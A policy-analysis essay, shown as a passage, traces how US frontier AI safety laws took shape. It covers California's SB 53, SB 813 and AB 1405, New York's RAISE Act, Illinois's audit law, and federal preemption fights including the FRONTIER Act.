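Newsom objected that the bill he vetoed applied only to the largest models. SB 53, which he later signed, has the same limit, and its revenue threshold narrows the heavier duties further. If that objection had been decisive, we would expect him to have vetoed both bills. His decisions make more sense if he was unwilling to impose a duty of care based on a model's size but willing to make large developers disclose their own safety practices.

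Better groundwork with the governor is a second possible explanation. Newsom had chosen the working group's leaders himself, and Li had been one of SB 1047's best-known critics, so companies could not easily dismiss the group's report as the work of safety campaigners, and Newsom would have found it awkward to veto a bill based on it. But the report also recommended third-party assessment, and SB 53 still lost its audit requirement. The report helps explain why Newsom accepted a disclosure bill, but the opponents' objections better explain which recommendations survived.

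The groundwork also depended on the veto of SB 1047, because Newsom announced the group as part of his response to that bill. If Wiener had started with a disclosure bill in 2024, Newsom might have signed it a year sooner, or he might have seen no need for it.

Circumstances had also changed. By September 2025 the largest developers were publishing safety frameworks, and several had signed the EU's code of practice, so complying with SB 53 would require little extra work. However, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies had already promised to publish frameworks. SB 1047 was still vetoed four months later, and its duties went well beyond that promise. Voluntary frameworks could make a difference only once the bill required little more than they contained.

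The law's narrower content therefore seems to be the main reason Newsom signed it after vetoing the earlier bill, and the working group made it easier for him to accept. This ranking of the two factors is tentative because it rests on two decisions by one governor.

### Whether SB 53 gave up too much

The case against the compromise is that a developer can comply with SB 53 by following a weak framework, with no outside check. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it was time to "go beyond transparency". He proposed compulsory third-party tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and wanted the government to be able to block releases that failed. OpenAI and Anthropic also supported Illinois's audit bill that year, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), which quotes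 Amodei's essay.

Supporters of the compromise can argue that if Wiener had insisted on a duty of care and Newsom had vetoed the bill again, California would have had no frontier AI law in 2025. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Ball suggested splitting it into smaller pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protection and transparency. Wiener did something close to this, and legislators elsewhere then built on the result.

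After the veto, some supporters of SB 1047 warned that the industry had rejected the best deal it would ever get and that the next bill would be harsher, but it was milder. Illinois later adopted an audit requirement, so California might eventually have done the same without the concession. Illinois acted in 2026, though, and with major developers in favour, so its law is weak evidence of what Newsom would have signed in 2025.

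### Regulators that compete for customers

California lawmakers returned to outside checks in SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 provides for "independent verification organisations", private bodies that the state recognises as qualified to assess the risks of AI systems. The idea grew out of academic work on "regulatory markets", a model the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield introduced in a 2017 book. She and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, applied it to AI in a December 2019 preprint.

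In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI quickly enough. But if governments leave the details to industry, they say, companies will make choices about acceptable risk that democratic institutions ought to make.

Hadfield and Clark propose that the government set an outcome, such as a reasonably low accident rate for self-driving cars, and then license private regulators that can show their methods achieve it. Companies would be required to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which would write detailed requirements, monitor their clients and penalise violations. A regulator overseeing banks, for instance, might build software to sample transactions and test each bank's AI systems automatically. Hadfield and Clark hope competition will encourage investment in such tools, which they think governments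 are unlikely to build.

The danger is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) answers that private regulators would compete on things such as cost, and not on how well they protect the public, because each must achieve the outcome the government sets to keep its licence. This works only if the government can define that outcome and tell when a regulator has missed it.

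*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version of the compulsory system. Ball wrote it while he was a fellow at Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI. A government commission would license several private bodies, and developers would choose whether to join one. Each body would publish safety standards, audit its members every year and be able to withdraw their certificates. In return, a certified developer could not be sued over harm that other people cause by misusing its model, unless the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

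Ball compares AI developers to telephone companies, which are not liable when a customer uses the phone to commit fraud. He imagines a world of apes in which someone discovers a spring whose water gives the drinker human intelligence. A business selling the water would not last long, he argues, if its owner were liable for everything customers did with their intelligence. He also worries that judges and juries without expertise in AI would otherwise write the first real safety standards, one unusual case at a time.

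In his acknowledgements, Ball thanks people on both sides of the fight over SB 1047, including Calvin of Encode and Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz. He also thanks Clark, and those who helped him find opportunities for "policy entrepreneurship". His contacts put him in a good position to act as a broker, but he was promoting his own design, which makes him closer to an entrepreneur in Christopoulos and Ingold's terms.

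### How SB 813 lost its legal shield

Senator Jerry McNerney authored SB 813, and Fathom sponsored it. The bill's detailed text dates from March 2025. Ball's paper refers to events from that month, so the dates alone cannot show whether the paper shaped the bill or set out a plan Fathom already had.

The March text gave companies more protection than Ball had proposed. A certificate would have been a defence against any claim for personal injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. The defence covered companies that used a certified system as well as those that developed it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff gave the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer.

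The staff's broader criticisms were that a developer, once certified, would have less financial reason to look for new dangers, and that certifiers competing for customers would be tempted to lower their standards. The bill lacked Clark and Hadfield's safeguard against this, because it set no measurable outcome, barred the Attorney General from modifying a certifier's plan and did not say how the Attorney General should monitor the certifier's work.

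Fathom, which sponsored the bill, could also have gained business from the bill. It told the committee that only a handful of organisations were likely to qualify as certifiers and that it was one of them.

McNerney responded by replacing the defence with a "rebuttable presumption", according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813* (2025). A court would assume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless someone presented evidence to the contrary. The analysis lists the committee's concerns and then the amendments made in response, so the committee probably prompted this change. The bill stalled in the Appropriations Committee that May, but the Senate passed a revised version by 31 votes to 7 in January 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 813*.

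| Version | Who approves the private bodies | Effect of a certificate or audit in court |
|---|---|---|
| Ball's paper | A government commission | Protects developers from claims over misuse by others, with exceptions |
| SB 813, March 2025 | Attorney General | Defence against injury and damage claims, except for intentional misconduct |
| SB 813, May 2025 | Attorney General | Court presumes reasonable care unless shown otherwise |
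| SB 813, January 2026 | A new state commission | No protection listed in the official analysis |
| SB 813, as signed | Government Operations Agency | Relevant evidence, but not conclusive |

Removing the legal shield changed the opposition to the bill. In 2025 the Consumer Attorneys of California had argued that courts could already consider a company's compliance with good standards and that no immunity was needed. By July 2026 the list of opponents no longer included them or the child-safety and technology-accountability groups that had joined them. The trade association TechNet still opposed the bill, but for a different reason. It had first complained that industry would be under-represented among the certifiers. It now objected that the bill lacked "clear incentives" to take part, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026).

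The July version would have created a seven-member commission to write two levels of standards, one for compliance with the law and a more demanding one for safety. Encode asked for the legislature to appoint some members, and McNerney agreed. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not write AI standards for every industry from healthcare to transport. The final law has no commission and no state-written standards. It is uncertain whether the Chamber's objection contributed to this change, because legislators were also trying to avoid duplicating a commission in another bill.

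### A committee chair's companion bill

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* describes the bill as "author-sponsored", meaning that it had no outside sponsor and its author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, promoted it herself. She also chaired the Assembly committee that examined SB 813. In 2026 she and McNerney announced they would work together, and the July text of SB 813 would have taken effect only if AB 1405 became law. She then presented SB 813 on the Assembly floor. Much of her influence would not show up in a count of campaign groups and their meetings.

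In a letter opposing AB 1405, the Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations had written that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" and that auditors had no common standards or professional rules. Her committee's staff drew on this argument. They concluded that the gap was the main obstacle to compulsory audits, and the two bills offered a way to close it.

The Assembly passed SB 813 by 67 votes to 6 on 30 August 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*, and no senator voted against the final text. Newsom signed both bills on 9 September.

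AB 1405 regulates anyone who checks whether a company's AI controls comply with state law. From 2029, these auditors must register with the state. They may not have financial or business ties that could impair their judgement, and they must keep their reports for at least ten years, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it. The signed law forbids them to seek or accept a job there only while they are taking part in the audit.

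Under SB 813, the Government Operations Agency must decide by 2028 how to designate verification organisations and when to suspend them. Applicants propose their own tests and methods. They may take payment from the companies they assess, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The agency must also set up working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that no developer has to hire a verification organisation or undergo an audit. McNerney told La Nación in *Oficial y confirmado* that the law carries out one of the main recommendations of the governor's expert group, but it does so only in part, because the state will recognise qualified assessors without requiring anyone to use them. Bauer-Kahan told CBS News in *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* that industry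 could not "grade its own homework", but the two laws still allow companies to assess their own frontier models.

The law also lacks both parts of regulatory markets that were meant to make private oversight effective: a public outcome that private regulators must achieve, and an obligation on companies to buy their services. It dropped the legal shield that Ball had proposed in place of that obligation. Companies may still want an audit as evidence in a lawsuit, to reassure customers or because another state requires one. It is unknown whether this demand will be enough to support a market of competent auditors.

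On 10 September Newsom signed SB 1119, which requires operators of companion chatbots to undergo independent child-safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. According to the committee's July analysis, the state had not yet enacted any AI audit requirement, despite repeated attempts. Legislators and the governor were evidently willing to require audits for a familiar harm to children before they did so for catastrophic risk.

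Nine days after signing the two audit laws, Newsom issued an executive order that brought some of their deadlines forward by about a year and asked experts how to strengthen California's existing AI safety laws. The order also raised the possibility of placing verification organisations inside frontier AI companies and of developing a government-verified "kill switch", but did not itself require companies to install one. Two years earlier, he had vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. He cited concerns about "recent incidents" when he signed the audit laws, and changed circumstances explain this shift better than any concession by campaigners.

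## New York, Illinois and the spread to other states

New York's governor signed a frontier AI law in December 2025, less than three months after Newsom signed SB 53, and Illinois followed in July 2026. Political scientists call this policy diffusion, in which one government's policy choice makes others more likely to adopt the same policy or changes the version they adopt.

Frontier AI bills have spread in at least three ways. Advocates who promoted a bill in one state take it to the next, as Encode and the Secure AI Project have done. Legislative drafters copy text already negotiated in another state, which saves work and lets a bill's author answer objections by pointing to an existing law. Legislators also coordinate directly, as CSIS reports key state lawmakers did on frontier AI. CSIS also reports that many of the same civil society groups worked on both the state bills and the EU's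 code of practice, in some cases with the same philanthropic funders.

Legislators in different states could also write similar laws independently if they reacted to the same events and heard from the same companies, so copied text is better evidence of diffusion than similarity alone. Illinois's *HB4799*, a bill from February 2026, had the same title as California's SB 53 and proposed a public computing resource called "ILCompute", evidently after California's CalCompute.

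Shared mistakes are even stronger evidence of copying. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the amended text of New York's law, penalises anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without filing a disclosure statement, but never defines that term. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the text of SB 315, has the same penalty and the same undefined term. New York's text came out about four months earlier, so the Illinois drafters almost certainly copied it or worked from the same draft.

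### New York's stronger bill

Assembly Member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, wrote the RAISE Act. They wanted a stronger law than California's, according to City & State (2025). New York's bill records, unlike California's, do not list outside sponsors, so it is hard to tell who else helped draft the text.

New York's legislature passed the bill in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that the bill would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage.

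The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs to train. It also covered some cheaper models made by distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. CSIS suggests that legislators added this clause because of DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model released that January. They probably dropped it later because developers could build small, dangerous models in other ways.

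Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B* gives the votes as 58 to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly. If those figures are right, both votes exceeded the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so the bill's later trouble did not come from weak support among legislators.

Companies and investors lobbied hard against RAISE. Alphabet and Meta concentrated their state lobbying on bills like it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). The American Prospect reported that American Innovators, a group aligned with Andreessen Horowitz, texted New Yorkers, urging them to oppose the bill. The magazine also found that supporters of RAISE had held a fundraiser for Governor Kathy Hochul. Its sources suggested that she had left the bill on her desk for months to extract as much as possible from both sides.

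### What the governor took from California

In early December, Hochul sent the legislature a version of RAISE with the whole text crossed out and replaced. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that the new text was nearly identical to SB 53.

Hochul was using a chapter amendment, a procedure in which New York's governor agrees to sign a bill if legislators promise to pass agreed changes soon afterwards. New York Law Journal (2025) describes it as an alternative to a veto that Hochul has actively used. The procedure gives the governor a say over individual clauses and makes legislators negotiate under a deadline. At first neither side would compromise. One person who spoke to Transformer for *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* saw little difference between signing the rewritten bill and vetoing it.

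They reached a deal, and Hochul signed the bill on 19 December. The agreed amendment became law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley. The amendment repealed and replaced the text the legislature had passed.

The final act uses California's revenue threshold and requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. It drops the ban on deploying models with unreasonable risks. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The start date moved from March 2026 to January 2027. One borrowed definition made the law slightly broader, because an incident now counts as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, not 100.

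Bores and Gounardes won some provisions that SB 53 lacks. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law, and large developers will pay its costs. Hochul had reportedly wanted a flat fine of $1 million, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), so the higher fine for repeat violations was probably a concession to the legislature.

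Bores blamed pressure from large technology companies for Governor Hochul's rewrite, according to Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure*. The lobbying makes this plausible, but it does not explain everything about her proposal. Transformer's sources said that Tech:NYC, the city's technology lobby, had preferred some of RAISE's wording to SB 53's. Hochul ignored those preferences in her draft and went further than the group had asked.

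SB 53 may explain Hochul's choice better. Without it, she would have had to write a compromise herself, sign a bill she disliked or veto an AI safety bill that had passed overwhelmingly. With SB 53, she had a finished law that another Democratic governor had already signed. Existing text that helps advocates start a campaign in a new state can therefore also help a governor there weaken a stronger bill.

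Both sides claimed success afterwards. New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), a press release for Bores and Gounardes, called the act "nation-leading" and said they had won despite millions of dollars in lobbying. San Francisco Public Press pointed out that the release did not mention the deal with the governor. Tech:NYC (2025) thanked Hochul for bringing the act largely into line with California's law.

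### Illinois adds an audit

Representative Daniel Didech proposed third-party audits in Illinois before SB 315 contained any text about AI. His earlier bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, covered frontier models, chatbots and children's safety. He appears to have filed it by early February 2026, judging by its number.

Senator Mary Edly-Allen, the chief Senate sponsor, used a different bill, SB 315, which had existed since January 2025 as a placeholder. Illinois leaders file placeholders so that members can insert real content late in a session. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, Edly-Allen filed the AI text on 11 May 2026, the Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 on 21 May, and the House, where Didech sponsored it, passed it 110 to 0 on 27 May.

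The bill already required audits at its first committee hearing, where John Curran, the Senate Republican leader, said that nothing in it would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Six days later Edly-Allen filed a new version of the whole bill. Schweikert (2026) reports in *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* that the amendments that week specified who could audit and what an audit should include. Curran objected before the text changed and became a co-sponsor after the bill passed the Senate, which is good evidence that his objection affected the wording, though others may have raised it too.

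Schweikert attributes the amendments to recommendations and requests from the state's emergency management agency, the Secure AI Project, Anthropic and Senate Republicans. The amendments delayed the main duties until 2028, protected proprietary information during audits, and required large developers to file disclosure statements and pay fees. She does not say who asked for which change. Anthropic had an obvious interest in protecting trade secrets, and the agency had an obvious interest in having developers pay for its work, but other participants could have wanted the same things.

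Under the final law, auditors must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may require auditors to read documents on its premises and may restrict their note-taking. The auditor reports on whether the developer substantially complied with the law's framework and transparency rules, and assesses its internal controls. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

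TechNet still objected after the amendments. Its representative told senators that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, said that no company in the United States was accredited to audit frontier models, according to Beecher Local's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026). He also said that audits would be expensive for start-ups, but this was a weak objection because the bill's audit duty applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Kudon did, however, expect more companies to pass that threshold as the industry grew.

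The complaint about missing standards was stronger. Didech told Capitol News Illinois that he had consulted House legal staff and that a working group of legislators had researched whether anyone could do the audits. The legislators found small specialist firms and large accounting firms that they considered capable, so they kept the requirement. Even if these firms are competent, the law leaves them to decide what "generally accepted auditing standards" means for frontier AI.

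Scott Wisor, the Secure AI Project's policy director, helped shape the bill but told WTOP that compliance audits were not enough. He wanted a later law to provide for outside judgements about the risks themselves and whether a model was ready for release.

### What the two statutes require

Some published accounts of the Illinois law get basic facts wrong. WTOP gave the threshold for catastrophic property damage as $1 million, but the statute sets it at $1 billion. WTOP also said that New York requires a single audit, but the state's amended act has no such requirement. CSIS gave Illinois's normal reporting deadline as 15 days, but the enacted text sets it at 72 hours.

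| | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective date | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Catastrophic harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Same |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Same |
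| Third-party audit | No requirement | Every year |
| Whistleblowers | No specific protection | Protects employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Disclosure statement | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same |
| Complying through federal rules instead | For incident reporting only | For the whole act, but only if the federal rules require equivalent audits |

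Illinois's reporting deadline and fines match New York's, and its whistleblower section resembles California's. The drafters therefore combined two existing laws and added an audit requirement.

### Other states, including Republican-led ones

Encode and the Secure AI Project backed bills by Republican authors in Utah and Nebraska, but neither had become a law comparable to SB 315 by July 2026, when Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed SB 315. Skadden counted SB 315 as the third state law of its kind, after California's and New York's, and the regular sessions in Utah and Nebraska had already ended.

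Not all Republican legislators object to the content of these bills. In Illinois, only five senators voted no, all Republicans, and the Republican leaders of both houses became co-sponsors. But Illinois Democrats had enough seats to pass the bill alone, so Republicans could improve it but not stop it. In a state they control, Republicans would be responsible for passing a law that their own president opposes. Trump's December 2025 executive order outlined possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. This may have deterred some legislators, though failed bills in two states are too few to show how much it mattered.

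Bills have stalled elsewhere too. In Massachusetts, which Democrats dominate, a bill similar to SB 53 had not passed by June 2026, when CSIS's comparison ends. Michigan's HB 4668 would require audits but let developers decide whether and how to report incidents. Republicans and Democrats each control one house of Michigan's legislature, and CSIS judged the bill far from final approval.

The first state to propose a policy is not always the first to adopt it. Virginia and Connecticut had adopted the independent verification organisation model by June 2026, according to CSIS. Newsom did not sign California's version, SB 813, until September, although its author had presented a detailed text in March 2025.

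### Whether only modest bills pass

CSIS compared six state bills with the EU's code of practice, the 2024 Seoul commitments and a model framework proposed by Anthropic, and observed that the successful bills stayed close to company practice. For example, none of the newer bills requires a shutdown capability, which was one of the most disputed parts of SB 1047.

Individual provisions fit this pattern less well. In Seoul, leading developers pledged to withhold models whose risks they considered unacceptable. The version of RAISE that the legislature passed would have made a similar promise compulsory, but the final law omits that duty. Companies had already accepted the principle, but the passed version would have let a court decide that a developer had misjudged the risk.

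The audit duty doesn't fit CSIS's pattern either, but in the other direction. Illinois adopted annual compliance audits of frontier developers even though they were not established practice and opponents had removed them from the California and New York bills. Even a company that already follows its own framework must open its internal records to outside auditors and publish the auditors' findings, which is considerably more than publishing a framework.

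Both cases fit a narrower rule. States have required frontier developers to disclose information, report incidents and submit to checks, but none of the three laws lets anyone overrule a developer's judgement that a model is safe enough to release. Who makes that decision may matter more than how closely a duty matches company practice.

Even this rule rests on little evidence, because the three laws are not independent tests of it. New York took most of its text from California, and Illinois took much of its text from New York. Social scientists call this Galton's problem: counting societies that copied a custom from one another as separate cases exaggerates the evidence. One bargain in Sacramento could explain most of what the laws have in common. CSIS itself suggests a "lock-in effect", in which other bills moved quickly towards SB 53 once its final text existed. If Newsom had signed SB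 1047 in 2024, New York and Illinois might have copied its duty of care, and observers might now conclude that states accept strong rules.

### Whether company support caused passage

OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for SB 315. In April 2026, OpenAI told an Illinois Senate committee that Illinois, California and New York could lead by adopting aligned rules. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI calls this approach "reverse federalism", in which similar state laws would serve as a national standard until Congress acted. Illinois legislators estimated that the three states make up about 40 per cent of the country's AI market.

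Company support came before the final votes, so it may have helped the bill. But the margins suggest that few votes depended on it. SB 315 needed 30 votes in the Senate and received 52, and it needed 60 in the House and received 110. Company opposition would have had to change 23 senators' votes or 51 representatives' votes to defeat it.

Company support may matter most to governors, who answer for a state's economy and can reject a bill alone. New York's legislature passed a stronger bill by large margins while big companies lobbied against it, and the bill lost its main restrictions only when it reached Governor Hochul. In Illinois, Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 as the legislature had passed it. The two governors might also have differed for other reasons. The New York bill, unlike SB 315, would have restricted deployment.

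There is also good reason to think the companies supported SB 315 because a law like it was already likely. By May 2026 they had to follow SB 53 and were preparing for RAISE, so most of the Illinois bill would add little to their work. Supporting it gave them a chance to influence the one large addition, the audit, and helped OpenAI's case that states should adopt matching rules. Kudon, whose group had wanted all three states to follow the same framework in the first year, complained that the audit broke with that plan.

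The companies do not seem to have come up with the Illinois audit requirement. Didech had proposed audits months before the companies testified, and he said legislators decided to keep the audits because of their own research. He had an interest in presenting it that way, but his earlier bill confirms part of his account.

Their support more plausibly helped the audit duty survive. TechNet argued that the audits were unworkable, but two of the companies that would have to undergo them supported the bill. The later start date and the protections for confidential material may have been concessions made to win that support. Correspondence between Anthropic and Edly-Allen's office could settle this if it showed that the company had made its endorsement conditional on particular changes.

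## The US Congress and the White House

OpenAI's plan for matching state laws assumed that Congress would eventually set a national standard. By 4 December 2026 Congress had passed no law on frontier AI safety, and the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on what such a law should contain. Advocates in Washington have sought rules from the White House, promoted bills in Congress and, with the most success, fought attempts to override state laws.

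### The 2023 executive order and CAISI

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023. A president can issue an executive order without a vote in Congress, but can use only the powers the president already has. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilisation, to make companies report their safety tests if they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. California later adopted the same threshold in SB 53.

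Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, led the work in the White House. That December, Politico reported that staff at RAND, a think tank with large grants from Open Philanthropy, had helped draft the reporting requirements. Outside experts could influence an order like this within months, without a committee hearing or a recorded vote. The order was also easy to undo, and Donald Trump rescinded it soon after returning to office in January 2025.

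The AI Safety Institute, created alongside the order, outlasted it. The Commerce Department announced the institute in November 2023 as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. In June 2025 Trump's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), it works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a voluntary basis. Voluntary testing continued after the reporting duty ended, perhaps because companies had less reason to object to the testing.

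CAISI still has no statute of its own, so a future Commerce Secretary could close it. A House draft from June 2026 would have established it in law and authorised $100 million a year for three years. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* traces that idea to a bipartisan House task force in the previous Congress.

Shortly before the House draft appeared, Trump also signed an executive order establishing voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to a news report on ArcaMax. In August the White House shared an outline of its review framework with a handful of companies but did not publish it. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that more than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked to see it and that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for a copy. Without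 public drafts, outsiders cannot easily tell who shaped the framework.

### What congressional aides told one advocacy group

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small group that lobbied Congress for AI safety laws, drafted legislation and discussed it with congressional offices. It urged them to pass it immediately, but mainly hoped they would use it after a crisis. Former CAIP staff say that the Republican aides they met, even in 2025, were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risks from AI, but were waiting to learn the Trump administration's position.

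Former staff blame part of the Republican resistance on Biden's 2023 executive order. They think advocates went around Congress to a Democratic White House, and Republicans then rejected the order along with the rest of his record. They urge advocates to endorse only bills with sponsors from both parties. They also think the order achieved little in return, because a company could report that a model seemed dangerous and still release it. Defenders of the order answer that Congress seemed unlikely to act soon, and that having to report bad test results gives a company a strong reason to improve them.

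These are one group's recollections, and aides have reason to be polite to visitors, but events in Utah fit them. A frontier AI bill by the Republican Doug Fiefia cleared a state House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Utah's Republicans apparently had little objection to the bill until the administration opposed it. Despite having defied the White House on AI, Fiefia went on to beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5.

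### The vote on the state-law moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, championed a Senate version that tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. Such budget bills need only a simple majority, so Republicans could have passed the moratorium without Democratic votes. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

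No single organisation ran the campaign against the moratorium. Forty state attorneys general from both parties opposed it in May, followed in June by 17 Republican governors led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas. AI safety groups, children's organisations, unions and populist conservatives such as Steve Bannon also lobbied against it. Some wanted to protect children online, others to protect musicians from voice cloning or states from federal interference. The coalition crossed party lines largely because its members could oppose the moratorium without agreeing on what an AI law should say.

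The decisive senator was Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican whose state has a law against imitating musicians' voices. Two days before the vote, she agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and artists. Opponents of the moratorium attacked the deal, and the next day she abandoned it and joined Democrats in proposing to remove the whole provision. Her quick reversal, with no other obvious cause, is good evidence that the campaign influenced her.

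Opposition to the moratorium was weaker than the 99 votes to remove it suggest, because Cruz himself voted for removal once he had lost. Republicans held 53 seats, so if every Democrat opposed the moratorium, the campaign against it needed only four Republicans. To reach 60 votes for a bill of its own, the campaign would have needed 13 Republicans.

### New attempts at preemption

Supporters of preemption have kept trying to enact it. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) records a failed attempt to add it to the annual defence bill. A Broadband Breakfast chronology is the source for most of the other attempts below.

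| Date | Attempt | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Preemption clause for the annual defence bill | Failed |
| 11 December 2025 | Executive order creating a Justice Department task force to sue states, and denying some broadband funds to states with "onerous" AI laws | In force, but cannot itself repeal a state law |
| 20 March 2026 | White House framework calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Proposal to Congress |
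| 4 June 2026 | House draft freezing state laws on how developers build AI models for three years | Replaced by a narrower bill |
| 1 July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission statement that federal rules override conflicting state AI laws | Proposal |
| 23 July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, barring new state duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting | In committee; its Democratic author now wants to let stricter state laws stand |

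Legal pressure can change a state's law without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026, while lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI were pending. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have hastened the replacement, but Colorado's legislators had already postponed the original act in 2025.

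### The FRONTIER Act

Congress passes few AI bills. The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute, tracked more than 150 in the 2023–2024 Congress, and none became law. The best-known AI-related statute since then, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, covers intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. State legislatures pass many more AI bills. A trade association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

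Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who wrote the FRONTIER Act, were unusually well placed to do better. Obernolte, a California Republican, has a master's degree in AI and founded a video game company. The Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) reports that he has stayed close to Trump's base. He co-chaired the House's bipartisan AI task force, and Trahan, a Democrat, was a member. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that both sit on the committee with jurisdiction over much of AI policy.

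On 4 June 2026 they published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It combined six-monthly audits of frontier developers with the three-year freeze on state laws. House Democrats' own AI commission rejected it within hours. The union federation AFL-CIO, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states objected to its preemption of state laws. In the Washington Examiner article *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, said the draft replaced "a state floor with a federal ceiling".

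Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, with narrower preemption than the draft. *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements from Representative Lori Trahan, credits the change to feedback. It quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode, who called the bill "meaningfully better" than the draft. The dates, Trahan's account and the direction of the change all suggest that critics influenced the text, but it is harder to say which ones. Trahan needed Democratic votes, so her party's commission may have worried her more than any campaign group.

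U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill's text, sets two levels of duty according to a developer's finances over the previous three years:

- A large developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it does.
- A very large developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. A federally licensed verification organisation must also judge whether its safeguards are adequate.

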